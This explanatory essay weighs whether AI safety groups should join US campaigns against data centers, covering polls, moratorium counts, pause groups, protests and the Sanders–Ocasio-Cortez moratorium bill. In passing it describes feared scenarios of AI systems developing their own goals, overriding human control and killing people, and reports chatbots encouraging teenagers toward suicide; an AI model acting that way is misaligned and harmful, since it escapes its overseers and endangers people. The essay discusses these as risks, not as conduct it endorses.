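# Whether AI Safety Advocates Should Join Campaigns Against Data Centers

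## Data center fights and the choice facing AI safety groups

Campaigns against data centers have become the most popular form of opposition to artificial intelligence in the United States. Residents run most of them, one town or county at a time, and complain mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. AI safety advocates are a separate and much smaller group of people and organizations working to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Some of them also want fewer data centers built, while others think the campaigns are a distraction or even harmful.

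### What happens inside a data center

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store files, run websites and, more and more, do the calculations behind AI. Small data centers existed for decades without much protest. The current fights are mostly over larger, "hyperscale" data centers. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the cloud more moratoriums on data centers* (2026) sets the threshold for that label at 5,000 servers. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict construction, notes that such sites often sprawl over a million square feet.

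The industry measures a data center by the electric power it draws, in megawatts or, for the biggest, gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). The Denver newspaper Westword cites a Pew Research Center figure that one AI-focused hyperscale site uses as much energy as 100,000 households, which is a little over 100 megawatts at average American consumption. The largest projects far exceed that. OpenAI has announced a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI on the prospects for an anti-AI coalition.

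AI companies use their computing capacity, which they call "compute", mainly for training and inference. To train a model, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Thousands of chips work on this for weeks or months, constantly exchanging results, so it helps a great deal to put them on one site with one huge power supply. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Because each request is a fairly small, separate job, a company can spread the work over many buildings.

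Training AI models and running them for users both take a lot of power, but safety advocates tend to care more about training because it gives a model most of the abilities that could make it dangerous. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about AI risk and has built a following by rebutting claims about data centers, estimates that the most capable models are trained at "maybe a dozen" campuses. His figure is a rough guess, and companies can switch chips between training and serving users, but it gives a usable picture of a handful of frontier training campuses and a great many other data centers that mostly serve users.

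AI developers have made much of their progress so far by giving models more compute. As long as they need more of it, they also need land, grid connections and permits, and a county board can refuse a permit. A zoning dispute could therefore matter to people worried about human extinction from AI.

### What the two groups are afraid of

AI safety advocates expect machines to eventually match and then exceed people at most or all mental work. Masley lists four things that could go wrong after that. People could use the systems as weapons. A small group could use them to lock in a totalitarian world government. Society could gradually come to depend on processes that no human can follow. Or the AIs could develop goals of their own and override ours, and we might die as a result. In March 2026, San Francisco hosted what Understanding AI describes as the largest AI safety protest in US history.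 Most of the people its reporter talked with there were primarily worried about AI taking over the world and killing everyone. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, have similar concerns. None of this is settled, and Masley thinks each of the four could turn out to be almost certain, impossible or somewhere in between.

Many safety advocates want a pause, meaning a halt to developing more capable AI models. A moratorium on data centers is a temporary legal halt to approving or building them. A government could impose either one without the other. Under a moratorium alone, a company could keep training better models in the data centers it already has.

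People who oppose a data center near them usually have concerns other than AI itself. In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents of local data centers to give their reasons in their own words (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or a wish to use the land for something else, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself. Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* describes a similar mix, along with anger at tax breaks and at the billionaires who own the tech companies. It also includes existential fear of AI among people's reasons for turning out.

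If a developer offered to bring its own power plant, recycle its cooling water, muffle the fans and pay for a new school, many of the neighbors would be satisfied, but a safety advocate would have gained nothing because the same model would still be trained there. Conversely, a mid-sized inference site behind a subdivision may be miserable to live next to and have almost no bearing on whether anyone builds a dangerous AI.

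### How big the opposition is

Gallup first asked about data centers in March 2026 and found that 71% of Americans opposed building one for AI in their area, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. Barely a quarter were in favor. Majorities of both parties opposed a local data center. In the same survey, 53% of Americans opposed a local nuclear power plant.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports 61% opposed in a survey that ended in July, up from 49% four months earlier. This is lower than Gallup's figure, though both polls found a majority opposed. Gallup asked specifically about data centers for AI and Annenberg about new data centers in general, which may explain part of the gap. Annenberg also found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a figure that did not change while opposition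 to data centers jumped. Safety advocates therefore already have a large audience for more regulation, but the surge of anger about data centers did not enlarge it.

Local governments have responded most often with moratoria, which in theory give officials time to study the problem and write rules. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) found that most run for 6 to 18 months, and that the most common initial term is 12 months.

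Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives the highest count of adopted measures, covering towns, cities and counties that had a moratorium or ban as of early October. The research firm SemiAnalysis found more than 300 moratoria that same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. In September, Adhikari counted 270 jurisdictions that had adopted a moratorium since January and another 25 that had extended one. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counted "at least 100" in July. The National League of Cities listed only 76 in August, including a few failed attempts, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

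The counts differ partly because they were made at different times and partly because there is no central register. The League does not claim its list is complete. The counts also use different definitions. Adhikari works for GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and markets the results to developers. Her headline number is 632, which includes places where a council member has introduced an ordinance or the staff have started a study. A fair estimate for moratoria and bans actually adopted by October 2026 is between 300 and 500.

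That does not mean 300 to 500 data centers were stopped. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for a "mega data center" when it adopted a moratorium on them on November 10 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). SemiAnalysis expected the moratoria it audited to delay only three projects. Campaigns also stop projects without a moratorium, by getting a rezoning refused or persisting until a developer gives up, so neither figure measures their full effect.

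Political action on data centers has moved faster than their construction. Greenwood cites a tally by Ballotpedia, an online reference work on elections, showing that voters favored tighter control in 46 of the 47 local data center measures decided in 2026 by the day after the November midterms. These votes took place where people already cared enough to force or call one, so the margin is unlikely to be the same everywhere. Some governors also support restrictions. In July, New York's governor ordered a halt of up to a year on state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere* (Ruddock, 2026), an advocate's account of the midterms, names the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine among those who have called for statewide halts.

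Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop construction of large AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. The bill would serve both causes because, as Understanding AI notes, it would give people living near data centers a reprieve and safety advocates some leverage over what the later law contains. Brookings found in July that the bill had gained relatively little support, partly because members of both parties feared losing ground to China.

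### The numbers and the reasons

On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people attended a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. The commission usually gets about three attendees and had to move to a bigger room. More than a hundred people spoke against a proposed billion-dollar data center, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. The township adopted a six-month moratorium that November, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI, which recounts these events, puts attendance at the record-breaking AI safety protest in San Francisco at 200. Earlier US protests on AI safety had drawn closer to 25.

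The comparison is slightly unfair, since the San Francisco organizer, Michaël Trazzi, was trying to reach employees of the AI company Anthropic and says he was not seeking the biggest possible crowd. Even so, turnout in a single township at least matched the national movement's largest. Teirstein and Yoder count more than 800 groups fighting data centers, in 49 states. These groups can ask a planning commission to reject a rezoning at its next meeting, and they can be in the room when it votes. Safety advocates have mostly worked through technical research and private persuasion of influential people, and no local board votes on whether a company trains its next model.

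Most of the people in the room at Howell came for reasons other than AI safety. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, a complaint that Understanding AI and Masley both consider greatly exaggerated. Once a project is canceled, its opponents may well stop campaigning, and they may not mind much if the developer builds it a hundred miles away. Some of AI's other critics dislike the safety argument and regard talk of extinction as industry hype. Brian Merchant, a journalist who covers labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left."

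A safety group cannot assume that people who oppose a data center will also support the group's policies. But some local activists do bring up where AI is heading in the long run, and Masley, despite his objections to the backlash, thinks its members are potential allies.

A group in this position has four options:

1. Join fully, which means organizing and testifying alongside the residents for the same demands. Someone worried about AI might do this because compute is a physical thing that voters can already refuse, while they have no comparable way to refuse a model.
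2. Ally on stated terms, working with a campaign on a particular shared demand while being open about which of its arguments the group does not accept. The appeal is that safety advocates might gain numbers and a hearing without having to pretend they came about the water.
3. Stay out, neither helping nor criticizing. This makes sense to someone who thinks that local wins mostly move buildings around and that a small movement's time is better spent on laws about AI models.
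4. Publicly oppose the campaigns, for example by rebutting their claims or speaking against a moratorium. Someone worried about AI might do so in the belief that the backlash spreads falsehoods, rewards politicians for the wrong remedy and makes the public worse at thinking about AI.

The same group could reasonably pick different options for a frontier training campus in one state and a small inference site in another. Some people also take positions between the options. Masley is closest to the fourth, but he says safety advocates should build good relationships with the people they are correcting. He tentatively suspects the backlash is "neutral to somewhat negative" for AI safety. He writes that the main way he could be badly wrong is if the backlash leads to a national moratorium together with export controls strict enough to limit China's ability to catch up.

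## Where pause and stop groups stand

The best-known pause and stop groups mostly want to prevent companies from training more powerful AI models, ideally by treaty. None has made a halt to data center construction its main demand. They could still support one as a second-best option or join another group's protest, and a few have come close to doing so.

### What each group is asking for

PauseAI, an international volunteer movement that began in 2023, has one of the more detailed proposals, which calls for a treaty among all members of the United Nations (PauseAI, 2024). A new agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would have to approve every large training run. Nobody could train a general-purpose model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, unless they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters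 (the internal numbers that training adjusts), took over 10^25 calculations to train, or seemed likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so these terms from October 2024 would now stop every leading developer.

Under this plan, inspectors would visit data centers, and governments would track chips and monitor energy use to catch anyone running a forbidden training job. Companies could keep building data centers as long as they didn't use them for forbidden training. PauseAI also lists some measures that would slow AI indirectly, such as a ban on training with copyrighted material. A construction halt would fit on that list, but PauseAI did not include one.

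*One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's 2026 review of its work, describes PauseAI US as fully independent, with only informal collaboration. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US called his group a big tent, open to anyone worried about AI for any reason who agrees with its proposed solutions. A resident fighting a data center can therefore join if she also wants a pause, but that doesn't settle whether the group's members should go to her zoning hearing. De Simone also wants to avoid "at all costs" the partisan split that developed over climate change. That is a reason for caution about campaigns led by environmental groups, although opposition to data centers has so far crossed party lines.

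Stop AI, based in San Francisco, wants a permanent international ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Morgan (2026), who interviewed one of its founders and one of its current organizers, describes a group divided over how much to talk about extinction. Its early banners and chants focused almost entirely on that risk. Stop AI began to widen its message after Matthew Hall became leader in the fall of 2025. Hall has said that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Wynd Kaufmyn, the organizer Morgan interviewed, now presents AI skepticism as a big-tent issue that includes weapons, surveillance, job loss and "mass resource use". One co-founder apparently saw this as a retreat, and the group expelled him after he hit Hall in a dispute over access to its money. Stop AI now addresses some of the residents' complaints, but talking about resource use falls well short of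 endorsing a moratorium.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's research to outline a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. The treaty's main terms do not include a halt to data center construction. Scher accepts that compliance would be hard to verify, partly because harmless AI work can look like dangerous work.

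MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, nevertheless met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sanders is the politician most associated with a data center moratorium, and he announced his moratorium bill the next month. His office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. MIRI would not call a construction halt a pause, and its leaders' meeting with Sanders does not show that it endorses his bill.

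It is unclear where ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute stand on the data center campaigns. ControlAI works mainly by briefing legislators and wants them to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organized the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause and an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. None of these demands concerns data center construction. The Future of Life Institute now gives its projects broader names, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Protect What's Human, which might appeal to people who have never thought about superintelligence.

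A pause or stop group that wanted to join a campaign against data centers could easily find one. In June 2026, more than 500 organizations asked Congress for a nationwide moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On the right, Humans First planned a national day of protest for July 18, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The organizations that wrote to Congress object to fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices. They add that data centers compound the harm AI is doing through lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. A safety group could accept much of the argument about AI's harms, but signing the letter would also mean endorsing the argument about water. In return, the group would get access to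 a coalition that plans to support local campaigns with national groups' money and members.

### The London march

On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI's British chapter organized the march with several other groups, chiefly Pull the Plug, which was a few months old. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. The group focuses on harm from existing AI products. It wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate together, to make legally binding decisions about how AI should develop.

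PauseAI's demand was much narrower. On its sign-up page, it called on the CEO of every AI company to publicly support a "pause in principle", which meant promising to back a pause if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors checked. PauseAI counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter already, because he had replied "I think so" when a journalist asked whether he would support such a pause.

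PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly that followed the march. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands of other people", which no other account supports. Even 300 was a large increase for PauseAI's British chapter, whose largest protest a year earlier had drawn fewer than 50.

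The march also brought PauseAI into contact with data center campaigners. When Transformer asked marchers about their worries, they often mentioned data centers and water. The organizers said they had the support of Global Action Plan, a group that coordinated several demonstrations against data centers around the UK the same weekend. PauseAI did not add data centers to its own demand.

Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes that everyone will die if companies build superintelligence, was unhappy with the mixture of causes at his first protest. He is otherwise optimistic about AI and considers the worry about water dumb. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), he complains that most of the speeches had little to do with the stated demand. One speaker attacked monopolies, and another objected to powering new data centers with nuclear reactors, as if that were obviously bad. He liked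 the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" and hated one that told CEOs and "techbros" to get back in the basement. He felt he had lent his presence to "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing".

The assembly afterward bothered him less, but it showed how a specific demand can get lost in a discussion. Three of the six people at his table were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. When somebody summarized their conversation for the room, extinction came first in a long list. People at another table reported that the one thing they could all agree on was that people should be able to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp.

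Hazelden still felt positive about PauseAI and thought it had not acted badly. He said he might go to another of its protests, but probably not one it ran jointly with a group he disliked. He accepted that groups with deep disagreements should be able to work together where they agree, but complained that the other side didn't seem to be cooperating.

Some of the people who replied to him had also been at the march, and they disagreed about what it meant. A full-time PauseAI volunteer thought his description was about right, but argued that the march was meant for journalists and the general public rather than for him, and that diluting the message had done little harm given the size of the crowd. Another marcher had tried to start a chant about everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence. Some people joined in, and he thought this was the only thing that made attending worthwhile.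 PauseAI's British members then had a long debate in their group chat about whether to use the word "techbro" at all.

They also disagreed about whether one camp had dominated the march. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls it a great success in bringing together two camps that had historically opposed each other, with both "represented in equal numbers". One person who replied to Hazelden guessed, from online sign-ups, that Pull the Plug's people outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one. PauseAI's sign-up page shows 92 people going, which would be under a third of the marchers, though people can march without signing up. Hazelden estimated that half the placards were in PauseAI's style, but PauseAI was handing them out. He suspected that the speakers had set the tone more than the crowd did, and that the other groups had supplied most of the speakers.

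One disappointed programmer doesn't prove that the coalition was a mistake, but Hazelden is close to the kind of person PauseAI needs. The British chapter says many of its members had never done grassroots advocacy before, and considers this a strength because such people appeal to the politically inactive majority. These members may also be the quickest to leave when a protest turns out to be about something other than what they came for.

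### Stop the AI Race

Three weeks later, on March 21, Michaël Trazzi tried a different approach in San Francisco with a protest called Stop the AI Race, which started outside Anthropic's office. Transformer put the crowd at between "a few dozen and a couple hundred", while Understanding AI put it at 200. The speakers included Soares of MIRI and Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US. A few talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves.

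The demand was again a conditional pause. Trazzi had passed up a bigger crowd to reach Anthropic's employees, and he wanted a specific request that they and the company's leaders could support. He told Understanding AI that he was thinking of employees who had joined believing the company would act responsibly.

He had learned this from a hunger strike. In September 2025 Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, sat outside Google DeepMind's London office and demanded that Google commit to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. The strike ended after two and a half weeks for health reasons, with no commitment from Google. Trazzi still considers it a success. It attracted a lot of press, he says support from Google employees was crucial, and four months later Hassabis gave his "I think so". PauseAI claimed the same remark as a win for its own two years of campaigning. Either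 could be right, but Hassabis was answering a journalist's question, and his conditional agreement committed him to very little.

Trazzi's method has an advantage with its chosen audience. An Anthropic engineer can support a pause that would bind every company without wishing her own employer harm. She would find it much harder to support a county board that blocks Anthropic's next data center while a competitor's goes up elsewhere. Keeping the request vague also helped, because the details of how a pause would work are complicated and tend to start arguments. The disadvantage is that most people won't give up a Saturday for a conditional promise from a CEO. Trazzi and others were excited that day to "have Bernie on our side", but Sanders was about to propose something much blunter than what they had come to ask for.

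### Why groups that share the fear disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether to involve the public at all. The traditional approach of working directly with policymakers won some policies, including parts of the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump then rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was set to weaken and delay its law. People who favor a mass movement think these wins didn't last because few voters cared about them.

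John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, wants safety advocates to "run full speed ahead" toward people who are worried about their children or about data centers. He calls these worries "side roads" to the same destination. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks they will never lead there. He argues that the AI safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and a vague public preference for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. In his view, data center moratoria rally a crowd but don't make great policy. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, cites data center water use as a topic where the two sides struggle even to agree on the facts.

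A 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, cited by Transformer, found that existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Sherman's side can argue that a cause in last place needs allies, and Leicht's side that those allies would drop it first if a bill had to be cut down. Both arguments seem right for any campaign that joins another's cause, so a lot depends on whether the shared demand would itself reduce the danger.

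PauseAI's British chapter is betting that as AI models improve, more people will get scared and look for the group with "pause" in its name. The chapter estimates, from very few protests, that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months. If that trend continued from 300 people in February 2026, a march of 10,000 would be about three years away, and the million-person march the chapter hopes for would come around the end of 2032. The chapter expects some AI disaster to speed up this growth. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive before then, and who doesn't want to wait for a disaster, has an obvious reason to consider joining the crowds already turning up at data center planning meetings.

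The groups also differ on how much one country can do. PauseAI and MIRI want a treaty because a country that stops alone may fall behind. A moratorium in one county or even one nation has the same weakness. But a group can hold this view and still support national action. PauseAI urged individual countries to pause right away, naming the United States and California in particular, and its British chapter is campaigning for a law to make AI developers liable for harm. For anyone who thinks a treaty is out of reach, the people with the most power over AI companies are their customers, workers, investors and local voters, and a permit is one of the few things those voters can withhold.

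Pause and stop groups disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI forbids it, and told prospective participants in the London march that the police knew about the event and families were welcome. Two of Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and started their own group because they wanted civil disobedience. Stop AI members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and hoped to use the resulting trial to put the question of extinction before a jury. In November 2025, an investigator for their public defender walked on stage at an event to serve a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO.

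Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that confrontation can work even when the public dislikes it. The British group Insulate Britain annoyed many drivers by blocking major roads, but it made home insulation a national issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. She warned that violence can taint a whole movement. Data center opponents mostly testify at hearings, hold protests and file lawsuits, so PauseAI members could join them without breaking their own rules. Activists who chain doors shut would probably be less welcome at a township planning commission.

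The table gives each group's position on data center campaigns as of the date shown. "Unclear" means its position is uncertain, not that the group opposes the campaigns.

| Group | Main demand | Position on data centers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Treaty halting training of more powerful general-purpose models | Inspections, no construction halt in its proposal; marched in London with support from a group that ran data center protests | October 2024; February 2026 |
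| PauseAI US | Pause on developing human-level AI | Unclear; welcomes anyone who accepts its solutions | Late 2025 |
| Stop AI | Permanent international ban on human-level and superintelligent AI | Unclear on a construction halt; now raises resource use | February 2026 |
| Stop the AI Race | Companies to pause if all others do | Construction halt not part of its demand | March 2026 |
| MIRI | Treaty banning large training runs and restricting research | Construction halt not among the main treaty terms; leaders met Sanders | August 2025; February 2026 |
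| ControlAI | Prohibition on superintelligence | Unclear | 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on superintelligence | Unclear | October 2025 |

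## Deciding what a campaign is for

AI safety advocates who want to join data center campaigns usually have three reasons. Blocking construction might delay dangerous AI. The threat of blocking it might give them something to trade for laws on AI models. And the campaigns are full of angry, organized people who might come to care about AI risk. Advocates often don't distinguish between these goals, but a campaign can achieve one and fail completely at the others.

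In Howell Township, the developer withdrew. The residents won, and some AI company may have been delayed slightly. Nobody secured a promise about AI models, because the developer had left and could no longer be bargained with. Whether the fight recruited anyone depends on what the hundred or so speakers did afterward. Now suppose a developer agreed to let inspectors check for dangerous training runs in exchange for its permit. Safety advocates would have gotten an excellent deal without causing any delay, but the neighbors who came because of the noise would have good reason to feel used.

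Before picking a campaign, a group needs to know its aim and how it would tell whether it was making progress.

| Aim | Evidence that it is working | Easily mistaken for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A company trains its next frontier model later than it otherwise would have | A count of moratoria or canceled projects |
| Bargaining power | A law, permit or contract that restricts AI models | Promises about power, water or noise |
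| Recruiting | People who came about a data center go on to work for AI safety policies | Large crowds and high poll numbers against data centers |

The case for delay depends on how much delay blocking a project causes, which may be very little. Bargaining can work with a modest delay if the company would make concessions to avoid it. Recruiting can work even if the data center gets built.

### Using a halt as leverage

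If Congress does nothing about AI, companies keep building data centers. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to reverse that. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt construction until Congress passed laws on AI. Companies that now benefit from gridlock would then need Congress to act before they could build again.

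The halt would cover any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It would also cover any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI, meaning either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single server rack. A smaller site could still count under the "at scale" test. The 20-megawatt threshold is low, about a fifth of what one AI-focused hyperscale site draws, and the halt would catch many inference centers along with the frontier training campuses. Projects already under construction would have to stop too, and companies could not upgrade existing data centers.

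The bill opens with findings, in which sponsors explain why they think a law is necessary. These start with "catastrophic consequences" and cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes us out, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders is plainly familiar with the safety argument. But of the ten people in his list of warnings, six are there at least partly for what they expect AI or robots to do to jobs, and only Hinton's entry mentions extinction.

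To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things;
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies to prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth;
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that the affected communities can reject them.

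Only the requirement for federal review deals with dangerous models, and its timing would bother many safety advocates. The review would happen before a company released a product, but by then the company would already have trained the model and might be using it internally. The treaty PauseAI wants would require approval before training. The bill's reporting rules don't cover models. They would have the Secretary of Energy publish each AI data center's water use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and several other things every quarter.

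The bill would also ban exports of chips, and of products containing them, for AI use in any country without comparable laws. The ban is meant to stop companies from moving the work abroad, though it is far from clear that it would. "Comparable" refers to the entire list of conditions, so a country with strict rules on AI models but no equivalent of the labor and subsidy rules might not qualify.

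This kind of leverage is somewhat circular, because a Congress with enough votes to halt construction industry-wide could probably pass an AI safety law directly. Still, the halt might be easier to pass because voters already want it. In a May 2026 poll by the climate news site Heatmap, 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans supported a nationwide halt to new data centers. Very few of them have an opinion on how to evaluate a frontier model. A harder problem is that no Congress can bind the next one, so a later majority could repeal the halt before any of its conditions were met.

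Campaigners can also use the threat of a halt to win concessions, and they have already done so. OpenAI and Microsoft have publicly promised to cover the energy costs of their data centers, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google have described plans to cut water use, according to Fortune (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois paused tax breaks and asked for a law on the industry's water use, energy use and non-disclosure agreements. The proposed state halts have similar purposes. Oklahoma's bill would stop construction until November 2029 while officials study water supply, utility rates, property values and siting, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). New Hampshire's would set up a committee on environmental impacts.

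None of these concessions restricts an AI model. Companies and governors have been giving residents roughly what residents ask for, and a company gives up less by paying for a substation than by letting the government decide whether it can release a product. A safety group would have to get its own demand added to the residents' demands, then keep it there when the company offered lower bills as a settlement.

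Voters might accept such a deal. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 57% opposed a local data center with no AI-specific rules. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38%, and 47% would accept the data center. But the institute is an advocacy group, and few people would object to the phrase "safety guardrails". The survey also offered no alternative to guardrails except having no AI rules. In a real negotiation, guardrails would compete with benefits such as $40 off the monthly electricity bill, and I would not assume that voters would choose guardrails.

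### The dispute over whether the bill is about safety

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks Sanders is sincerely worried about AI but has written the wrong bill. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser calls the bill a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that regulating buildings to limit compute is an indirect way to slow AI, and that tying safety to utility costs and union labor makes Congress less likely to fix any of them. Purser would rather have Congress take separate measures to fund an AI safety institute with real authority, protect whistleblowers and control chip exports. An earlier statement by Sanders, Purser notes, discussed the environment and electricity costs first, then jobs, and AI safety last.

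One reader commented that this was out of date. The March announcement opened with a promise to "ensure the safety of humanity", and safety came first among the conditions. The reader argued that, with the export controls added, the proposal was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". In a reply also published in Asterisk, Purser agreed with that description and accepted that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it were politically plausible. But Purser said the provisions still focused just as heavily on labor and resources, and saw no reason to use America's lead in chips to get other countries to adopt them.

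Both are right about the text, which puts safety first and then turns mostly to other issues. In bargaining, the number of other conditions matters more than the order, because Congress could trade any of them away or grant them in place of the safety review.

Another reader defended the bill as a way to build a coalition. People drawn in by concerns about the environment or jobs would hear about the risks to society from someone who took those concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the movement for more housing, which includes both developers and socialists. On this view, the bill could fail in Congress and still be useful for recruiting supporters.

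### Recruiting from the campaigns

Some safety advocates want to use local fights over data centers to introduce their ideas to people who would never read a paper on AI risk. A county drafting a data center ban could add a clause barring companies from releasing untested models there. The county probably has no power to enforce it, but a legal fight would get people asking what an untested model is. A ballot measure could raise the same question across a state, even if it lost.

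David Karpf, in *The data center bankshot*, makes a more ambitious argument, though AI safety is not his goal. Karpf, an academic who writes about the tech industry, thinks AI is a financial bubble that depends on a steady supply of product demos and confident predictions. He argues that local opposition slows the industry down, which makes investors doubt that the predicted future will arrive on schedule. The bubble then pops, and tech leaders lose much of their power over what happens next. He admits that data center energy use would not make his top ten worries about AI. But he argues that people hate where AI is going and have no outlet for that hatred, and that a state or local representative might listen to them.

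Each of those steps could fail. For example, investors might decide that scarcity makes existing data centers more valuable. Karpf's point about having somewhere to put the hatred doesn't depend on any of these steps, and it is the point that matters for recruiting.

Astra Taylor, an organizer who co-founded the Debt Collective, and Saul Levin made a related case in the Guardian in response to Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability. Buck argues in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* that a moratorium would be a "massive strategic blunder" for the left. She wants to regulate AI as a public utility and fears that a halt would shift the burdens to places with weaker rules. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but thinks ordinary people need leverage to get it. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she describes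 data centers as local "chokepoints" where people can meet and refuse something together. She hopes this will lead to regulation, a jobs guarantee and a commitment to green energy.

A safety group would therefore be competing with others to recruit the same people. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) also call the campaigns a starting point, but for a fight against concentrated corporate wealth and power. They regard much of the politics of "AI safety" as marketing by AI companies and want organizers to reject it.

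### What opponents say they are worried about

Most opponents don't say they object to data centers because they worry about advanced AI, which is the motive that would make the recruiting argument strongest. In Gallup's survey of opponents' reasons, 14% gave general negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Another 13% cited specific concerns such as misuse, ethics and privacy, according to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*, and 12% worried about jobs or AI replacing employees.

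Masley concludes that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how much the first two groups overlap. Adding the people worried about jobs could bring the figure to as much as 39%. But very little of this resembles the fear that AI will escape human control. Masley would love the backlash to be about that fear, but he doesn't think it is.

People who attend local meetings sound much the same. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90% of public comments across hundreds of local government meetings were negative, with concerns about water and power. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (University of Virginia's National Security Institute, 2026) asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Anyone who thought the data center might contribute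 to the end of the world would presumably ask for more. 22% said they would accept only payments above $1 million, but that is roughly what one would expect from people who don't want to change their minds for money.

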